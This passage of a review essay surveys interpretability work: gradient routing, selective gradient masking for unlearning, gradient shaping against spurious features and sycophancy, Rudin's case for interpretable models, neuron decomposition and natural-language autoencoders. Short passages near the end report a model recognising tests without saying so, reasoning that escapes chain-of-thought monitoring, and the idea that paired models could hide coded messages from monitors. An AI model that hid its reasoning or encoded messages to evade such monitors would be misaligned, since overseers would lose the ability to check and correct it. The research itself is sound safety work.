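Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the loss almost untouched and changed the gradients instead. Ordinary training computes gradients by working backwards from the loss. To find how an activation v affects the loss L, it adds up the effects through every later activation u that depends directly on v. Gradient routing multiplies each of these contributions by a number α, which the designer sets separately for each example:

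∂L/∂v = Σ α (∂L/∂u)(∂u/∂v)

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting an α to 0 stops the network from learning from the example along that path. The network still computes its output in the usual way, so it can process an example with weights that the example doesn't update.

In the first test, an autoencoder compressed handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Gradients from images of 0 to 4 could pass only through the first 16 numbers, and gradients from images of 5 to 9 only through the last 16. The researchers also penalised the size of the activations to encourage the halves to specialise. They then trained a new decoder to rebuild all the digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It succeeded for 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every image of 0 to 4. An autoencoder trained only on one group of digits can usually reconstruct the other, so training on different digits does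 not automatically produce this separation.

They next trained a language model with 303 million parameters and gave the word "California" its own channel in the residual stream. Wherever "California" was the next token, gradients in layers 6 to 18 could pass only through that channel. After training, the tokens whose output weights aligned most closely with the channel were "California" and its variants, followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and other places, including "Sacramento". Adding a single number to the channel made the model write about California. They had not routed any of the other places, so related features had ended up in the channel without being labelled. This saves labelling, but the designer can't fully control which other features end up there.

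### How unlabelled examples end up in the same place

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and suggest that it happens in three steps. First, training on labelled examples builds useful features in the chosen region. Those features then help with related unlabelled examples, because the whole network still runs on them. As a result, the network makes smaller errors on the related examples, so there is less pressure to learn the same features elsewhere.

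To see how this could work, suppose the region contributes a to an answer, the rest of the network contributes b, and the right answer is a + b = 1. Both start at zero, and each example changes them in proportion to the remaining error. Labelled examples change only a, while unlabelled ones change both. If 80% of the relevant examples have labels, b grows a fifth as fast as a, so a ends at about 0.83 and b at about 0.17. Deleting the region then removes most of the answer. If a developer instead discarded the labelled examples and trained on the others, b would eventually reach 1.

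Cloud and colleagues compared routing with a design that has separate experts for labelled and unlabelled text. In that design, removing the expert for labelled text removed the topic only when every relevant example had a label. Unlabelled examples never passed through that expert, so the network could not use what the expert had learned when processing them. This supports the idea that absorption happens only if the region helps process unlabelled examples.

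The separation was much less clean in a model with 700 million parameters. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the neurons were also important for much besides virology. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text but only 0.03 above on ordinary text, so the lasting damage was mostly to biology.

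### Masking the weights directly

Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the activations. This also stops learning signals from reaching earlier layers, while the weights leading out of the blocked neurons can still change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed selective gradient masking, which computes all the gradients normally and then sets some of them to zero just before the weights change. To confine biology to one region, it treats training examples as follows:

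| Example | During the forward pass | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole network runs | Only the biology region |
| Uncertain | The whole network runs | All |
| Confidently labelled as something else | The biology region is set to zero | All except the biology region |

The last row trains the rest of the network to work without the region, which the developer can later delete.

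In a test with stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to confine Spanish to a small region of a model with 64 million parameters. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled among the uncertain examples. After they deleted the region, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The ratio of these two token counts, which they call leakage, was 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled and was lower in larger models, though the largest was still tiny by current standards.

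Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by measuring how much text in each language would change the weights with no masks applied. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text mainly changed the Spanish region, as expected if absorption occurs. But both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts. The size of the updates alone therefore can't explain why so little Spanish leaked, and the researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

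### What the masking costs

Shilov and colleagues also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and confined biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. They compared masking with two filters, one that discarded biology articles and a stricter one that also discarded medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A negative number means it would need more.

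| Text | Masking, region deleted | Biology filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Related sciences | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filtered models do better on general knowledge because they use the saved compute to train on more of it. Masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it also considerably reduced knowledge of the related sciences. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since medicine and chemistry draw on the same facts.

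For a developer who wants an understandable model but doesn't want to remove anything, the relevant results are those from before deletion. At that stage, an ordinary model could match the model's performance on biology with 85% less compute, because biology articles could change only a small part of the network, too little to learn the subject well. A looser version widened the region to 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles change some shared weights as well. That figure fell to 30%, with almost no loss of performance elsewhere, but deletion was less thorough, at 88% instead of 99%. So even without a penalty term, the designer has to trade isolation against performance.

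The deleted knowledge was also hard to restore. Retraining the model to an ordinary model's level of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, about as many as after strict filtering. After RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model, it took 13 million. This is good evidence that most of the biology knowledge had been in the region. But the region may still be hard to interpret because the masks, like Golechha and colleagues' clusters, do not separate the features inside it.

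### Does separation reduce collateral damage?

Interpretability researchers have long assumed that removing knowledge from a network does more damage when that knowledge shares features with everything else. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this with selective gradient masking in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia text and applied the masks during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps. They did not delete the biology region afterwards.

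To measure separation, the researchers averaged each article's activations in the final layer and compared the averages for biology articles with those for articles on unrelated topics. The two groups moved further apart as the share of masked steps grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. A model that trained normally for the first 40% of its steps was still among the models with greater separation, although Fraser and Wielopolski had argued for shaping a network early, before its structure becomes hard to change.

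Wybitul and colleagues then applied three standard methods for removing knowledge, none of which used information about the masks. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With two of the methods, the loss on unrelated topics rose about four times less in the most separated models than in the one without masking. With the third, it rose about 1.3 times less, and the error ranges overlapped. One of the first two methods, RMU, did very little collateral damage to begin with. Under RMU, the model with 20% masking also did about as well as the more separated models, so more separation did not always reduce the damage.

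The text and the removal methods were the same for every model, so the differences must come from the models. Entanglement is the likely cause, but masking also concentrates biology in fewer weights, and that alone could make it easier to remove. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that changing entanglement may also have changed other properties. They also trained only one model at each level of masking, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the pattern, including the exact position of the jump.

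### When training works around a blocked direction

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a broader plan to control what a network learns from each example. Goodfire names gradient routing among its inspirations. The essay gives the example of a language model trained on mathematics written in pirate-speak. Ordinary training would make the model better at mathematics but also make it talk like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder can split the gradient into contributions from named features, so a designer could in principle keep the contributions from mathematics and discard those from pirate-speak.

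The obvious way to do this is to remove the pirate direction v from the gradient g, leaving g − (g · v)v. Goodfire argues that this eventually fails if talking like a pirate still lowers the loss, because the network can learn to do it using other directions. Goodfire's principle is therefore "not to fight against gradient descent". Gradient routing fits this principle because it lets labelled examples reduce their loss by updating a chosen part of the network, whereas projection blocks the easiest route without providing another.

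The essay includes no measurements to support this claim, but researchers at the company later tested closely related methods. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Either the bird or the background was therefore enough to predict the label. With ordinary training, the classifier reached 51.6% accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

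They found the background's direction v from pictures of the same birds pasted onto both backgrounds. Then they penalised the classifier for relying on it. If s(z) is the score for an answer given activations z, the simplest version of the loss is

L = L_task + λ × average of (∇s(z) · v)²

The penalty is zero when a small change along v does not affect the score. Keeping v fixed improved accuracy, but the network began to represent the background along a different direction that the penalty did not cover. Recomputing v every 50 steps tracked this change and raised accuracy on the worst combination from about 85% to 95%.

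Removing a feature directly from the activations also failed, but less obviously. At a middle layer, the researchers applied LEACE, a method that makes the average activations for land and water identical, so no linear probe should be able to tell land from water. A newly fitted linear probe had an AUC of only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. But a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers.

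For example, suppose two activations a and b are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that they are equal over land and opposite over water. Both average zero over either background, so their averages don't distinguish land from water. But |a + b| is 2 over land and 0 over water, and a ReLU layer can compute it as ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b). The background is hidden from every linear probe, yet the next layer can recover it perfectly. Simply projecting out the background direction at the same layer gave a similar result. The original probe was at chance, but the nonlinear one still worked.

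A fixed direction can also remain effective. Fel and colleagues trained the language model OLMo 3 7B on pairs of better and worse answers, which normally makes it more sycophantic, meaning it more often abandons an answer when a user objects. When they penalised reliance on a sycophancy direction, sycophancy stayed near its earlier level and the model kept most of its benchmark gains, whether or not they recomputed the direction. The original direction's AUC for detecting sycophancy fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.93, but a refitted linear probe still detected it perfectly.

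The two tasks differ in how much evading the penalty would reduce the network's errors. In a simplified linear model, Fel and colleagues derive that a blocked feature reappears at a rate proportional to its correlation with the remaining errors. The background predicted every bird label, so blocking it left large errors that using the background could have fixed. A language model used to judge OLMo's training answers labeled less than 1% of them sycophantic, so learning sycophancy another way would probably have reduced OLMo's errors very little. This is consistent with Goodfire's argument, which requires that learning the concept help the network fit the data. Blocking a direction may therefore work on one dataset but fail on another where the same feature is more useful.

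## Interpretable training or explanation afterwards

Whether it makes sense to constrain a network's training depends on how serious the constraint's drawbacks are and how well people could explain the network without it. Researchers disagree about both, partly because they are thinking of different kinds of models.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using interpretable models wherever a prediction can seriously affect someone's life, such as in medicine or bail hearings. A separate explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful, because an explanation that perfectly matched the model's computation would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and users can't tell which ones.

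An explanation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. The linear model may have used race to approximate what COMPAS computes from age and criminal history.

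Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Three if-then rules based on age and past crimes predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. If each input has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped far more, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

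These examples all use structured data, in which people have already chosen meaningful features, such as a person's age. A network that reads pixels or text has to construct its own features and may mix them. Rudin says that vision models can also be interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy. Koh and colleagues' results on X-rays fit that claim, but their bottleneck models were less accurate than an ordinary network at identifying birds.

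Rudin claims only that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not inevitable, so finding one task with a trade-off would not refute her. Stronger counterevidence would be an important application where skilled teams, free to rework the data, repeatedly failed to match a black box with an interpretable model, but Rudin had not encountered one. General language modelling may be the closest case so far, since OpenAI's researchers don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

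### The burden of showing that performance survives

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, raised the opposite worry when discussing its first report. Its researchers were open to changing how a predictor is trained, but feared that in the worst case this could make the predictor perform much worse. They held that anyone who changes the loss must argue that the predictor will remain as good. Highly polysemantic neurons might work better, in which case a method that has to succeed in the worst case must be able to handle them.

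The toy models show why this could happen. When features are rare and dimensions are scarce, sharing dimensions between features gives a much lower loss than dropping some of them. Extra neurons can remove the conflict, but they require more computation, which a competing developer could use to improve capability instead.

Ordinary training may itself push networks toward mixed features, though. Many developers use weight decay and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Both may lead a network to spread a feature over several neurons, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. If developers could get the benefits of these methods another way, they might make features less mixed without hurting performance.

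The best evidence against the Center's worry would come from pairs of large models trained on the same data with the same compute, one with a constraint and one without. The comparison should include rare skills, because losing them barely changes the average loss. Guide Labs reports a small, constant penalty for its concept layer, but its direct comparisons use models much smaller than Steerling. Even if the constrained models did as well in every test, that would not fully meet the Center's standard, which also covers untested cases.

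### Splitting neurons without changing the network

If mixed neurons do perform better, a developer could leave them in place and separate their features afterwards. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, do this without changing the network's function. Before its nonlinearity, a neuron computes

a = Σ wⱼqⱼ + b,

where qⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the previous layer and wⱼqⱼ is that neuron's contribution. DUNE assumes that unrelated inputs activate a neuron through different neurons in the previous layer. It has four steps:

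1. Collect the parts of images that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Compute the contributions for each part, rescale them to the same total length and group similar patterns into clusters.
3. Create one subunit per cluster. Each weight goes to the subunit, or group of subunits, whose clusters depend on it most. If none clearly stands out, all the subunits get an equal share.
4. Add the subunits together to recover a.

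Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and violins. It has a weight of 2 from a fur detector, 2 from a string detector and 0.6 from a detector of curved edges, which both objects have. Splitting the neuron gives a dog subunit with weights (2, 0, 0.3) and a violin subunit with weights (0, 2, 0.3). A dog that activates the fur and edge detectors at strength 1 produces 2.3 in the dog subunit and 0.3 in the violin subunit, which add up to the original neuron's value of 2.6.

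A random division of the weights would also add up to the original, just as Steerling's logits add up whatever its concepts are, so exactness alone does not show that the subunits are meaningful. Bağcı and colleagues therefore compared the subunits with sparse autoencoders on the image model DINOv2, using eight times as many units as the original layer. In the table, coherence measures how similar a unit's strongest inputs are. The prediction score measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation across the whole dataset, including weak activations.

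| Units | Coherence | Prediction score | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The subunits also made interventions more precise. When the researchers suppressed a concept such as "cake" in a captioning model, the captions kept more of the other objects than after similar interventions on the original neurons or on sparse autoencoders.

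DUNE shows that readable units don't always require an approximation. This weakens Rudin's argument about unfaithful explanations, because DUNE's explanation is the same network written differently. The subunits are cleaner than the original neurons, but most are still active to some degree on most inputs, sometimes negatively, and subunits of different neurons can represent the same concept. The method covers linear layers and the simplest convolutions, but not attention heads. It also cannot separate dogs from violins if both reach the neuron through the same mixed neurons in the previous layer.

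Developers therefore have less reason to constrain training if they only want clearer units to label, but they still have a reason if they want a simpler computation. Splitting the neurons of Kumar and colleagues' disordered skull network, for example, would not give it a single mechanism for drawing both halves of the face. The case for decomposition would be weaker if people could not use descriptions of the subunits to predict how the network responds to new inputs, or if large models split into more parts than anyone could check.

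### Whether ordinary neurons need untangling

Others think ordinary networks need neither constraints nor decomposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition. The essay revisits InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. Nearly all of that layer's neurons (99–100%) were easy to interpret after architectural improvements like those later networks use to learn better, with the network's size and training data unchanged.

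If this is right, it supports Rudin's view that performance and interpretability can improve together. It also makes interpretable training and explanation afterwards less distinct options, because changes meant only to help the network learn also made it easier to interpret.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with two unrelated functions could still have one on each pole. The estimate also depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on which functions count as related.

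Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic evidence from a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of the neurons, a language model could distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison because it is often about a different subject. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

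A model can have readable neurons and still use too many of them for a person to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

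Neurons also look cleaner when they are judged by what they contribute instead of what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's activations at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels, so its output is consistent even though its inputs look unrelated. A neuron could still pass this test if it contributed one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others.

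Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, in which Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. A blind study could test the essay's central claim by asking outsiders to label randomly chosen neurons from both their strong and weak activations. If they often found unrelated functions in the same neuron, the features of ordinary networks would look much less separate. The group inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% figure.

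### Reading activations as text

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full mechanistic accounts have been difficult to produce, but translating activations into text is proving workable. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

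Part of the reason is that developers have to monitor the models they already have, and can't wait for someone to train equally capable ones that are easier to interpret. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so this kind of monitoring may miss more.

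*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate a language model's activations into text. The method trains two copies of the model, one to turn an activation vector h into a written description and the other to turn the description back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases where the model represented a conversation as a test but did not state this in its output. The researchers checked their findings with other methods.

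The training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true. In principle, the two copies could use odd word choices as a code, much as a concept score of 0.6 instead of 0.9 can carry a second message. The descriptions became more informative over training in three Claude models, but a fluent description can still be wrong. According to Lindsey's update, monitoring based on activations is not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

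Plausible explanations are weak evidence in general. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it had not corrected for the huge number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. Researchers can check for this by running the same tool on an untrained network. If the explanations look just as good, they reveal little about what the trained network learned.

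A stronger test would train two models to behave in the same harmful way, one with a structural constraint and one without, and give both to auditors without telling them what the behaviour is. If the auditors could find it only in the constrained model, that would be a strong argument against relying on explanation afterwards. If they did equally well with both, the constraint would be hard to justify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran roughly half of this test. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents without them.

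### Small interpretable models as test beds

A small interpretable model can be useful for testing interpretability tools, even if nobody would choose it for practical tasks. When researchers know which features a model has, they can check whether a tool finds them, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their sparse model. Sparse training takes a lot of compute, but this matters less for a test model because it can stay small.

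Small models can also suggest what to look for in ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues' account of how their sparse model counts brackets gave them a specific mechanism to look for in dense models. Dense models also fail on long lists, though perhaps for another reason.

A test bed can mislead a whole field. Cammarata thinks InceptionV1 did, because its architecture made its later layers unusually messy and researchers took the mess to be a general property of networks. A one-layer language model that Anthropic studied in 2023 may have had a similar effect. Its median neuron scored 0 for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, far worse than Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B would suggest. Models trained to be interpretable could mislead in the other direction, because sparse features are easier to find in a network that training has forced to be sparse.

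Researchers could check whether test beds are useful by ranking several tools on how well they recover known features in small models, then ranking the same tools on how well they predict the effects of interventions in large ones. If the two rankings were unrelated, success on a small model would be no reason to trust a tool on a large one. Failure might still be informative, since researchers have little reason to trust a tool to find unknown features if it can't find known ones.
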